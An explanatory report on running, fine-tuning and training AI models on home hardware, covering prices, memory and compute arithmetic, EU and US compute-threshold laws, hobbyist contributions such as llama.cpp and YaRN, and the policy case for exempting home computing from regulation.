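# AI computing at home and what it means for regulation

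## Home AI hardware and the laws on computing power

AI computing at home means running, adapting or training artificial intelligence models on hardware that a private person owns. It depends on open-weight models, whose learned numbers (the weights) anyone can download and run on a large enough machine. Well-known examples are Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models, both from Chinese companies. Once downloaded, a model needs no internet connection, and its developer cannot see what the user does with it or switch it off.

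Home-scale compute is AI-capable hardware that an individual owns and runs, from one graphics card to a few dozen. A large data centre holds many thousands of data-centre chips, which are processors that manufacturers build and sell for large AI facilities. Companies use data centres to train frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time.

Governments have begun to regulate AI through the computing power used to train it. Several laws now set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a developer takes on legal duties. This amount is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers in a training run. Legislators wrote these laws with data centres in mind, and home machines fall almost entirely outside them. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether that is a sensible exemption or a loophole, and the answer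 depends partly on what the machines can physically do.

### The machines and what they cost

The simplest home AI machine is a gaming PC. Its graphics card, or consumer GPU, performs many small calculations in parallel, which suits both games and AI models. The top card is Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of its own memory and launched in early 2025 at $1,999. Few people can buy one near that price now. In Germany the cheapest cost over €5,200 in September, about two and a half times the list price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). Reported dollar prices range from $5,000 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*) to $9,000 (TechRadar, *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch*).

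Some owners put several cards in one case and split a model across them. One RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts, so four can draw 2.3 kilowatts, more than an ordinary American wall socket supplies. Owners therefore cap the power of each card, run a second circuit, or settle for older cards that draw less.

Since 2025 manufacturers have also sold small desktops whose main processor and graphics processor share one large pool of memory, which can hold a model too big for any gaming card. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) compared prices in makers' American stores on November 28. The cheapest machine with 128 GB, built on an AMD chip, cost $3,499.99. Microsoft's, on an Nvidia chip, cost $5,999.99, and Dell charged $7,901 for one with GB10, the chip in Nvidia's own small desktop, the DGX Spark. Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro* (2026) reports from a review that a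 192 GB machine from GMKtec costs $6,799 and peaks at 198 watts. Apple's Mac Studio competes in the same market, and Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* compares it with the DGX Spark.

Hobbyists also buy data-centre cards second-hand when cloud companies replace them. Nvidia's V100 came with up to 32 GB of memory and its successor, the A100, with up to 80 GB. Most of these cards have no fan of their own, and some need a socket that no home motherboard has, so using them at home takes some handiwork. They also blur the distinction a regulator might want to draw between data-centre and home hardware, because they are data-centre chips used at home.

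Owners can also link whole machines. *How and Why We Bought 4x DGX Sparks* (Ellis, 2026) describes a small software firm that started with two of Nvidia's desktops joined by a fast cable. The firm then bought two more because the larger models would not fit on any single consumer GPU, though Ellis calls the purchase "painful and hard to justify". An individual with enough money could copy this set-up.

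Memory is the cause of most of the price rises. The memory chips in a home AI desktop come from the same supply that data-centre builders are buying up, as Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026) explains. Framework, an American computer maker, launched a 128 GB desktop at $1,999 in February 2025 and was charging $2,459 by January 2026. The cheapest comparable machine in Voltgrid News' November list costs 75% more than Framework's launch price, though the comparison is rough because the storage differs. Graphics card prices have risen too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest card in stock in ten countries, found a rise of 35% in three months. Even Nvidia's entry-level RTX 5050 rose from $310 to $420 in the United States in one month.

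Prices for hosted models, which run in a data centre and are billed by use, held steady or fell over the same period, according to Digital Matters. The case for buying a home machine on cost alone therefore weakened during 2026.

### Why memory decides which models run

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called parameters. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the processor has to read the parameters used for each token. The parameters therefore need to be in memory that the processor can reach quickly. If they don't fit, the machine has to fetch some of them from slower memory or from disk, and the model may run very slowly or fail to load.

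The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. The small model in Voltgrid News' *Mistral Multimodal Embed (Clipstral)* (2026) has 1.24 billion parameters and a 2.48 GB file, which is two bytes per parameter.

At that precision a model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 GB, twice what an RTX 5090 holds. Quantization gets round this by storing each weight with fewer bits. The software groups the weights into small blocks, records a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to one of a few levels on that scale. Four bits allow 16 levels. The rounding costs some accuracy, usually little at 4 bits and a good deal more below that. The sum for the 32-billion-parameter model is then:

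32 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 GB.

A model whose weights take up about 16 GB at 4 bits each needs a little more memory for the scale factors used to convert the weights back to usable values. It also needs working space, mostly for a cache of intermediate results that grows with the length of the conversation. In a typical model of this size, the cache takes about a quarter of a megabyte per token, so a text of 32,000 tokens (roughly a short book) adds about 8 GB. The total of about 24 GB fits on a 32 GB card. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB for its 4-bit weights alone, which would require at least sixteen such cards.

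The table applies the same calculation to the machines above. It sets aside a fifth of the memory as working space, a guess that suits moderate use by one person.

| Machine | Memory | Price in late 2026 | Largest model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $5,000 to $9,000 | about 50 billion parameters |
| Four RTX 5090s in one case | 128 GB | $20,000 or more for the cards | about 200 billion |
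| Desktop with shared memory | 128 GB | $3,500 to $7,900 | about 200 billion |
| Larger desktop with shared memory | 192 GB | $6,799 | about 300 billion |
| Four linked 128 GB desktops | 512 GB | $14,000 to $31,600 | about 800 billion |

Memory beyond what a model needs does not improve performance. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) follows up a test of two versions of the same Dell desktop, one with 64 GB of memory and one with 128 GB. They performed equally until the 64 GB version ran out of its 58.8 GB of usable memory.

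Memory also limits speed, because the processor has to read the weights again for every token and can go no faster than memory delivers them. An RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 GB a second, so with 16 GB of weights it could produce at most about 110 tokens a second. A DGX Spark reads about 270 GB a second, which would limit it to about 17 tokens a second with the same weights. Shared-memory desktops like the Spark can hold far bigger models, but they run them more slowly. Many of the largest open-weight models reduce this slowdown by using only a fraction of their parameters for each token, though all of the parameters still have to be in memory.

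The measured speeds are usable. In tests reported by Voltgrid News, the fastest machine for a single user, a $3,999.99 Corsair, ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at 19.8 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. With eight simultaneous requests, an ASUS desktop was fastest, at 40.0 tokens a second in total, or five per request. Total speed rises with more requests because one pass through the model's weights can serve several of them.

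### Running, adapting and training a model

Inference, which is running a finished model to get answers, is the lightest of the three jobs. It takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. A modern card can do more arithmetic than this requires, so the constraint is memory.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model. The standard method needs much more memory than inference because it stores several extra numbers for each weight: the direction in which to adjust it, and a running record of past adjustments. This comes to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 GB for the 32-billion-parameter model, which is more than almost any home computer has. Hobbyists instead freeze the original weights in 4-bit form and train a small set of added numbers, often under 1% of the model's size. This takes somewhat more memory than inference, and a single large card is often enough.

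Training from scratch is mainly a matter of arithmetic. The rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token of training text, so what counts is how many FLOP a home machine can deliver. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, equate 100 gaming cards with 33 of Nvidia's H100s, the data-centre chip that serves as the common yardstick. One H100-equivalent is about 990 trillion operations a second. One gaming card is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second at its peak. Real training runs never reach the peak, and 40% is a fair figure for a well-run one. There are about 31.5 million seconds in a year, so:

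3.3 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 4 × 10^21 FLOP a year.

This is a generous estimate, since it assumes the card trains day and night all year. At that rate, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens, a decent-sized collection of examples, takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about four hours on one card. Training a tiny one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens takes about eleven days. Training the 32-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, a realistic amount for a modern model of that size, would take one card about 700 years.

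Home users can run and adapt models that they could never have made themselves, because nearly all of the computing that goes into making a model happens earlier, in someone else's data centre.

### Why regulators turned to computing power

Compute governance means regulating AI through the hardware used to train and run it. Chips are physical objects, while the other two ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are information that anyone can copy at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), the standard account, describes four properties that make chips a good target for regulation, all of which are weaker when the chips are in a home.

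Home AI hardware is harder to detect than a frontier training run. A frontier run needs thousands of chips in one place, with enough power and cooling for all of them, which makes it hard to hide. GMKtec's 192 GB desktop draws less power than many gaming PCs and is about as loud as a refrigerator.

Chips are excludable, meaning that a government can stop a particular buyer from getting them, as the United States does with its export controls. Exclusion works at the point of sale but does little about cards that people already own and can resell privately. A shop that sells a graphics card also doesn't know whether the buyer wants it for games or for AI.

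*Quantifiability.* Chips have known speeds, so a regulator who knows how many chips a company used and for how long can estimate the size of a training run. The same calculation works for a home card, as shown above, but nobody collects the inputs. Training FLOP is also less informative for a home machine, because the owner starts from weights that already took an enormous amount of it to produce.

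*Concentrated supply.* A handful of companies design advanced AI chips and even fewer can manufacture them, so rules need to reach only a few firms. This property holds up best for home hardware. The gaming card and the H100 both come from Nvidia, and the past year's prices show how heavily the home market depends on the same suppliers as data centres. Data-centre demand for memory made home machines much more expensive without any government action. Ownership of home hardware is not concentrated, however, because retailers sell the cards to a very large number of people.

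Most proposals for checking compliance stay within these limits. Baker and colleagues cover only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, which they present as a way to oversee frontier development without intruding on smaller activities. But their framework also requires states to verify that nobody has assembled a large, decentralised collection of chips, which could include home machines. A stricter treaty proposal would set its threshold at 16 H100s, or about 48 gaming cards by the same ratio.

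### The thresholds in force

The European Union has the lowest thresholds. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Legislators amended it in 2026, and it takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The rules on general-purpose models already apply. Under these rules, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these rules. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market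 access* (Stan, 2026).

Below that line, providers of any general-purpose model have a lighter set of duties, chiefly to document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data. European Commission guidelines (2025) put the lower limit of this category at about 10^23 FLOP for models that generate text, speech, images or video. Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider, with duties for the part they changed, only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

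In the United States, state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations. *California SB 53* (2025) took effect at the start of 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes its final amendments, made in March. Most of the Illinois law, which the governor signed in July, also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Unlike the other two, it requires independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three as laws about transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

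Congress may replace these state laws. The draft Great American AI Act uses the same 10^26 threshold, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that would override state AI laws for three years.

The table below shows how long a home user would need to reach each threshold at 4 × 10^21 FLOP per card per year. The last column is for 24 cards, close to the upper end of home-scale compute, and assumes they work together without losing efficiency.

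| Line | FLOP | One card | 24 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: modifying the smallest general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22 | 8 years | 4 months |
| EU: training a general-purpose model | 10^23 | 24 years | 1 year |
| EU: presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 2,400 years | 100 years |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10^26 | 24,000 years | 1,000 years |

For nearly everyone, then, these laws require nothing. A person who downloads a model and runs it privately has not trained anything, and the AI Act's duties for users of AI systems do not cover personal, non-professional activity. Ordinary fine-tuning falls short of the one-third rule by a factor of thousands or more. A determined hobbyist with a couple of dozen graphics cards, and the money to power them, could in principle cross the EU's lower computing thresholds within months. Even that person would take on duties only by releasing the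 resulting model in the EU, and those would be the lighter ones.

California counts FLOP cumulatively, so the compute behind a "frontier model" includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. Read alone, that definition could cover a model that a hobbyist fine-tuned in an afternoon, if the original model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The definition of a "frontier developer" seems to prevent this. It covers a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model, so the original company's FLOP don't count against someone who adapts its work. The law doesn't exempt individuals as such, but they use too little computing power to qualify. The $500 million revenue threshold often associated with the law determines only which developers face its heavier duties.

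None of these laws regulates possessing hardware. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that California and New York place duties only on model developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that supply computing power, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The weak point of these laws is their assumption that training compute tracks danger. Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the 10^26 figure never had a strong technical basis. Developers can derive a small model from a large one, by quantization or by training it on the large model's answers, and keep much of the ability with a fraction of the compute. Such a model may fall below every threshold and fit on a home machine. Under EU law, the Commission can designate smaller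 models as risky and can change the threshold. In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and require further legislation. The state's first official review of its definitions is due by January 1, 2027.

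## What hobbyists do with their own machines and what it has produced

No law requires owners of home AI hardware to register it, so there is no official count of them. The available figures come from companies, websites and volunteer surveys. Some include home users with everyone else, and the rest miss most home users.

### How many people run models at home

The largest user count comes from Ollama, whose free program downloads and runs an open-weight model with a single command. The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers* gives the company's own figures from July 2026 of 8.9 million developers a month, double the number in January, and close to a million installs a week.

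Those two figures measure different things. Doubling to 8.9 million in six months means a net gain of under 200,000 users a week, so roughly four installs in five added no lasting user. Those installs may have come from second machines, reinstallations, automated set-ups on company servers, or people who tried the program and gave up. The monthly figure is more useful, but it isn't a count of homes either. Ollama says it is used at 85% of the 500 largest American companies, and it also rents out cloud computers for models too big for the user's machine. The published total doesn't separate these uses.

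llama.cpp, the free program that does the actual calculating inside many such tools, is harder still to count. Other applications come with a copy built in, as the desktop chat program Jan does according to StorageReview (2026), so many people use llama.cpp without ever downloading it by name.

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, publishes download counts. Any request for a model's files counts as a download, including requests from automated programs. An enthusiast who tries twenty models in a month adds twenty downloads, while a company that keeps loading one model onto new servers may add hundreds in a day. Once somebody has the file, they can copy it to other machines without adding to the count. The site also hosts a very large number of adapted models, which are the nearest thing to a record of what hobbyists produce. However, a listing rarely shows whether the work was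 done on a gaming card at home or on a rented data-centre chip.

*The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out that usage rankings from companies that pass requests on to hosted models never include small models running on people's own machines. Internet scans find only the home servers that their owners have left exposed.

The best evidence of how many people run models at home comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum where users discuss running open-weight models themselves. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected its posts from March 2023 to January 2025 and found 61,408 different commenters. Most people who run a model at home presumably never post about it, and some who post don't run one, so this is a rough minimum for a period that ended almost two years ago.

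The number of regular home users therefore probably lies somewhere between the tens of thousands and several million. People in the business can't narrow that range much. In *Ask HN* (2026), a January discussion thread, someone who had built private AI systems for three years said they had no idea how big the market was and had met more people researching such a system than people who had one.

### Why they do it

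Lee and colleagues read 134 of the forum's discussions closely and sorted the reasons members gave for running models on their own machines. The main ones were privacy, control, cheap experimentation and freedom from the content filters of commercial models. The researchers selected busy threads and didn't poll anyone, so these reasons can't be ranked.

Surveys of "self-hosters", people who run their own email, photo storage or other online services, do rank motives, though for a broader hobby than running AI at home. In deployn's *Self-Hosted Survey 2025* (2025), which had more than 850 respondents, 31% gave fun as their main motive, 17% privacy, 17% independence from other companies, 12% learning and 7% saving money. In Sholly's *2025 Self-Host User Survey Results* (2025), which had 4,081 responses, privacy was also the leading reason after the hobby itself. Respondents volunteered for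 both surveys, so they are likely to be keener than the average self-hoster.

Privacy matters most to people who handle other people's confidential information. In *Local Inference with LLMs*, Mattheij (2026) describes running a business that examines companies for investors and signs confidentiality agreements with heavy penalties. Drafts of its reports are usually ready only on the afternoon they are due, which leaves little time for proofreading. Uploading a draft to an AI company would break the agreements, so the business proofreads with a model on its own hardware. Lee and colleagues found a forum member who used local models in therapy, also for privacy.

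People who run local models also seem to trust them with more personal information. *PrivacySIM* (2026) reuses survey data on 277 chatbot users, in which those with their own local models reported sharing most kinds of personal information more often than the others did. That trust is only partly justified. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) explains that running a model on one's own computer keeps the calculation there, but the prompt still passes through other software, which may save it to disk, leave it in memory, or serve several users without keeping them properly separated.

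Forum members mostly use "control" to mean that the model stays the same. A company can change a hosted model overnight, and one member's work broke after an unannounced update. They also use it to mean being able to run "uncensored" models, which hobbyists have fine-tuned to refuse less. Members use these for horror fiction and erotic role-play, among other things, and many find the filters on commercial models patronising.

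The cost motive is the easiest to check. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Ditching the cloud for local AI*, describes using two mini PCs to process millions of tokens a day and save on fees for hosted models. Whether this pays depends on the price of the alternative. Else (2026), in *Selfhosting my AI chats*, pays €0.539 per million tokens of output from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model that a European company hosts. The $3,999.99 Corsair desktop from the speed tests above writes 19.8 tokens a second for a single user. If it never stopped, the sum would be:

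19.8 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 million tokens a day, worth about €0.92.

That is about €340 a year, so the machine would take roughly ten years to earn back its price, not counting electricity. Serving many requests at once or doing work that mostly involves reading would shorten this considerably, because a machine takes in text much faster than it writes. One forum member calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted service. The $20 excludes hardware, and the hosted price works out to five cents per million tokens, so the model must be very small. Another member estimated that an Apple machine would need six years at full load to match OpenAI's prices.

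Buying hardware for light use rarely saves money. But on a gaming PC that someone already owns, each extra experiment costs only the electricity. Lee and colleagues found that people tried more things when they weren't charged by usage.

### llama.cpp and its file format

The most widely used hobbyist contribution is a program that Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, wrote in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA language models on the main processor of a MacBook. Meta had just given the models to researchers, and somebody had leaked the weights, but Meta's software was written for a large Nvidia card, which most people didn't have. Gerganov wrote the program in plain C and C++ and stored the weights at 4 bits each, which cut the smallest model from about 14 GB to about 4 GB. Gerganov described the first version as one evening's work. It used a library of mathematical routines that Gerganov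 had already built for a speech-recognition program.

Volunteers then added support for other chips and better compression. In mid-2023 a contributor, Iwan Kawrakow, introduced formats that use more bits for the parts of a model where rounding does the most damage and fewer elsewhere. Users tested the results, and Lee and colleagues describe a case in which one forum member compared compressed versions of a model and others contributed measurements at 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits.

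Updates to llama.cpp also caused trouble for users, because they kept changing the file format and models that people had already downloaded stopped loading. One experienced member made a separate version, KoboldCpp, to give users more stability. In August 2023 the llama.cpp project introduced a new format, GGUF, and forum members pressed for everyone to adopt it. A GGUF file holds the weights together with the vocabulary and a description of the model's structure, and developers can add new kinds of information without breaking older files.

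llama.cpp and its GGUF file format are now standard. SitePoint's *Local LLMs Are Getting Easier* (2026) reports that most consumer tools for running models are built on llama.cpp, and that the same GGUF file works on Windows, Mac and Linux. Of all the hobbyist contributions, this one owes the most to home hardware, because its whole purpose was to get a model to run on a laptop.

### Longer texts, from a Reddit post

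In 2023 the LLaMA models could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, about three pages of text. They encode word order by rotating pairs of numbers, each at its own speed, a little like the hands of a clock. The fast pairs distinguish neighbouring words, and the slow ones distinguish distant passages. Beyond 2,048 tokens, the slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training, and the output becomes nonsense.

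In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev posted a simple remedy: dividing every position by four. A text of 8,192 tokens then fits into the range the model was trained on. The positions of neighbouring words end up closer together than they were in training, so the model needs a short round of fine-tuning. Researchers at Meta, who had found the same method independently, published it that month and acknowledged the hobbyist's post.

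Days later a Reddit user called bloc97 posted a version on r/LocalLLaMA that worked without any fine-tuning. In LLaMA, pair number *i* turns by *b*^(−2*i*/*d*) radians per token, where *b* is 10,000 and *d* is 128. To stretch the text length by a factor *s*, bloc97 replaced *b* with:

*b* × *s*^(*d*/(*d* − 2))

For a fourfold stretch, this comes to about 40,900. The fastest pair (*i* = 0) keeps its speed, so the model can still tell neighbouring words apart. The slowest pair turns at exactly a quarter of its original speed, and the pairs in between slow down by intermediate amounts.

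Bowen Peng, who had posted the idea on a hobbyist forum as bloc97, refined it with three co-authors into a method called YaRN later that year. DeepSeek used YaRN to extend its V3 model from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000, and OpenAI used it in its gpt-oss open-weight models in 2025. Home hardware played little part in developing it. Peng shared the original code as a notebook for Google Colab, a service that lends out data-centre chips through a web browser, and the YaRN team trained its models on computing time donated by AI organisations.

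### Fine-tuning on one card

Low-memory fine-tuning began at the University of Washington, where Tim Dettmers and colleagues published QLoRA, the 4-bit method described earlier, in May 2023. QLoRA let them fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB card. In March 2024 Answer.AI, a small research company, worked with Dettmers and others to extend the approach to a 70-billion-parameter model on two 24 GB gaming cards.

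Two Australian brothers, Daniel and Michael Han, made such methods faster. Their program Unsloth, released in late 2023, replaces the calculations that fine-tuning repeats most often with hand-written versions that keep fewer intermediate results in memory. By their own figures, this roughly doubled the speed and more than halved the memory needed. The work involved checking other people's code closely, which led Daniel Han to report eight errors in the public software for Gemma, Google's open-weight model, in 2024. The maintainers of widely used libraries adopted the fixes. The brothers have since turned Unsloth into a company.

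Hobbyists also contributed by sharing work. Lee and colleagues describe WizardVicunaLM, a fine-tuned model that a forum member released along with a new training method. Commenters wanted it in other sizes, but its creator couldn't afford to train them. Other members donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and posted compressed copies.

Much of the recent work involves fitting bigger models onto old or modest hardware. *AI On Your Gaming PC* (Williams, 2026) describes Strata, a program by a developer called Niko1221 that runs a 125-billion-parameter Qwen model on a gaming computer. The model consists of 24,576 small "experts", and each token needs only ten of them. A program can therefore keep the experts in use on the graphics card and the rest in slower memory.

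*Caveman repurposes old mining rig for local AI* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November a hobbyist got a 120-billion-parameter model running on an old cryptocurrency-mining rig. The rig's mismatched graphics cards have 72 GB of memory in total, enough to hold the model's weights, which need about 60 GB at 4 bits each. Mining rigs connect their cards through very slow slots, but the link was only about 10% busy because each card held a different part of the model, so only a few thousand numbers had to pass from one card to the next for each token.

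These projects have no record of wide adoption yet. They do show that hardware too old or too small by the usual reckoning can still run fairly large models, which makes it harder to draw a legal line based on a machine's specifications. (Hobbyists have also found faster ways to train models through small experiments, which a later section covers.)

### Do home machines build skills?

In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 79% of developers who were learning something new wanted to improve their AI skills. The published highlights don't cover home hardware, and most of this learning could happen just as well on a hosted service.

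Universities teach people to run models themselves. The University of Illinois (2025) offered an introductory session for people who wanted to try it on a desktop or laptop. Course notes from the University of Delaware list five reasons for choosing a local model, starting with privacy and intellectual property. USF Libraries recommends self-hosting to researchers with confidential data. These examples show that teachers consider the skill useful, but they don't measure what students learned or whether students needed their own machines to learn it.

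The evidence on careers is only anecdotal. Lee and colleagues found forum members who sell fine-tuned models or install private systems for businesses. In a discussion on the website TLDR, one developer describes building a trial system for a client on a 24 GB Mac Mini. The system takes 10 to 20 minutes to extract the data from a document, and the client receives up to 80 orders a day, which would take 13 to 27 hours to process. The developer concluded from this work that modest hardware is enough for a demonstration but real workloads need more.

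The famous cases are weak evidence that owning hardware helps people learn. Gerganov and the Han brothers founded companies on their hobby projects, but they were already capable programmers, and the thousands of people who bought a graphics card and learned little rarely get attention. Settling the question would require comparing similar people with and without their own hardware, and no such study seems to exist.

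The evidence is weakest for independent safety research. Earlier studies reviewed by Lee and colleagues found that access to a model's weights helps this work, because researchers can examine the inside of the model and test its safeguards more thoroughly. That supports open weights more than home hardware, since a researcher can study the same weights on a rented chip for a few dollars an hour. There are no figures on how much of this research takes place at home.

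### Rented chips, borrowed models and upkeep

Much of what people call home or self-hosted AI relies on computers they don't own. Else's chat program, for example, runs on a server at home, but the DeepSeek model runs at a commercial provider, so only the interface and settings are Else's own. StorageReview complains that many supposedly local apps are really cloud clients that can also connect to Ollama. In deployn's survey, 27% of self-hosters used a rented server. Fine-tuning is especially easy to move to a rented machine, since a job that takes a few hours hardly justifies buying a graphics card.

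The models come almost entirely from large companies. The forum r/LocalLLaMA takes its name from Meta's model, and its members know they depend on these companies. One told the forum that people could no longer make a good model in a garage. Hobbyists have made models smaller, faster and more adaptable, but if the companies stopped publishing weights, hobbyists would have only the models already released to work on.

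Running a system also takes time, which price comparisons usually leave out. Haldar uses Ollama regularly and would like local models to succeed, but in *The case against local LLMs* doubts that most people will ever want to do this work. Factories once generated their own electricity, but they gave it up when the grid arrived because somebody had to look after the generators. Haldar expects AI to go the same way, with local models surviving among enthusiasts, much as some people still run their own email servers.

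In the developer survey behind Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% of respondents named computing costs as an obstacle to using open models, 24% named maintenance and 23% named the complexity of deployment. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. These were developers building AI into software, so a beginner at home would probably find the upkeep harder. Upkeep also includes installing security fixes. In March 2026, AnythingLLM, a popular program for asking questions about one's own documents, turned out to have a flaw that let an attacker run code on the user's machine through the model's reply. The developers fixed it, according to StorageReview, but each owner still had to install the update.

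Electricity use and heat are a nuisance too. In the same TLDR discussion, *Do you own local AI hardware?*, jgarr describes paying about $11,000 for a collection of machines that would now cost $30,000. One of the most powerful is off much of the time because it uses so much electricity and gives off so much heat.

Home computing produces little on its own, as the sceptics say, but that doesn't make the hobbyists' work unimportant, since the large laboratories adopted some of it. Of the contributions above, a ban on home hardware would have hindered llama.cpp the most and YaRN hardly at all.

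### What idle computers could add

Most computers do nothing for much of the day. In *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues at Hazy Research, a computer science group at Stanford University, propose sending easy questions to a small model on the user's own device and hard ones to a data centre. They estimate that this would add 30 to 40% to America's inference capacity without any new data centres.

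The estimate compares two stocks of hardware as of about 2025. On one side are 70 million AI-capable PCs and Macs, each performing 150 trillion operations a second. On the other are 14 million data-centre chips of the H100 class, at 2,000 trillion each. (These are operations on 8-bit whole numbers, so they are not comparable with the FLOP figures above.)

(70 million × 150) ÷ (14 million × 2,000) = 0.375, or about 38%.

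The device count is an estimate that combines about 40 million recent Macs, 20 to 25 million PCs with Nvidia gaming cards, and 10 to 15 million other PCs with AI processors. It includes computers in offices and schools, so the number in homes is smaller. Speeds also vary widely around the average. The dedicated AI processor in Apple's M4 chip performs about 38 trillion operations a second. If the Macs and the other AI PCs all run near that speed, gaming cards must supply around four-fifths of the total computing power, even though fewer than a third of the machines have one.

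Raw speed also overstates what home machines can do. A laptop with one user spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, while a data centre uses each pass through the model's weights to serve many users. Laptops also run on batteries, and their owners might not agree to lend them out. Data-centre operators have added many chips since 2025, so the percentage has probably fallen.

Dunnmon and colleagues also make the bolder claim that the hybrid system could answer two to four times as many questions as data centres do alone. They assume that a small model can handle 88.7% of ordinary one-off questions with about a sixth of the computation the large model would need. Most of the gain comes from switching to the smaller model, which a data centre could do by itself. The last column below applies their assumptions to a data centre that runs both models and uses no home devices.

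| Easy questions correctly sent to the small model | Hybrid system, by Dunnmon and colleagues' estimate | Data centre running both models |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.1 times as many answers | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 3.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 100% | 2.6 times | 3.9 times |

The hybrid figure drops in the last row because the calculation sends every easy question to home devices, which then can't keep up. If the work were divided better, the home devices would add at most their own 35 to 40% to what the data centre could do.

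That would still be a lot of computing power, and it would use chips that people have already bought. But data-centre chips do the same work with less electricity, an advantage that Dunnmon and colleagues put at 1.4 times or more for the same model. The estimate also covers only inference, where each device can answer a question by itself. Training a model across millions of separate machines would require them to exchange data constantly, and the estimate is not evidence that home computers could do that.

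## The case for leaving home computing alone

People who want governments to leave home computing alone have different reasons. Researchers who design chip-based controls on AI think home machines matter too little to be worth policing. Free-market campaigners in American state politics consider owning and using a computer a basic right. Some AI researchers value privately run models because they give people an alternative to relying on a handful of large companies.

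### Why advocates of compute governance exempt it

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposes five guardrails for compute governance, one of which is to exclude small-scale AI computing and chips that aren't made for AI. Sastry, Heim and their co-authors write that many worries about compute governance, such as threats to privacy and the concentration of power, are most serious if governments apply it to computers of every size, which they do not propose.

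The exclusion follows from their reasons for targeting chips in the first place. Controls on chips work well only if officials can tell risky computing from the rest without prying into everybody's affairs. In 2022 high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of all advanced chips, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced. Frontier training also cost far more than a household could spend. The authors put the price of renting enough computing power for a run of 10^26 FLOP at no less than $100 million. That looks low even on their own assumptions, which are H100s running at 30% of peak speed and costing $5.60 an hour:

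10^26 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 3,600) × $5.60 ≈ $520 million.

Another of their guardrails would reserve controls imposed in advance for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. For lesser harms, governments usually fine or tax whoever is responsible after the harm occurs. A rule on home machines would therefore need evidence that they contribute to a catastrophic risk, which is a much stricter standard than evidence that people sometimes misuse them.

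Baker and colleagues arrive at a similar exclusion for practical reasons. If a treaty required inspectors to account for every group of 33 H100s, they would also have to establish that nobody had quietly bought 100 gaming cards, which do the same work, from shops. That would mean checking ordinary buyers. Inspectors of large data centres would also rely partly on random samples and on approximate measurements such as power use, so small amounts of computing would fall within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues therefore set their limit at thousands of chips. Even 1,000 H100s equal about 3,000 gaming cards, roughly a hundred times a large home set-up.

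They admit that this limit leaves a gap, because a frontier model might not have to run at large scale to be dangerous.

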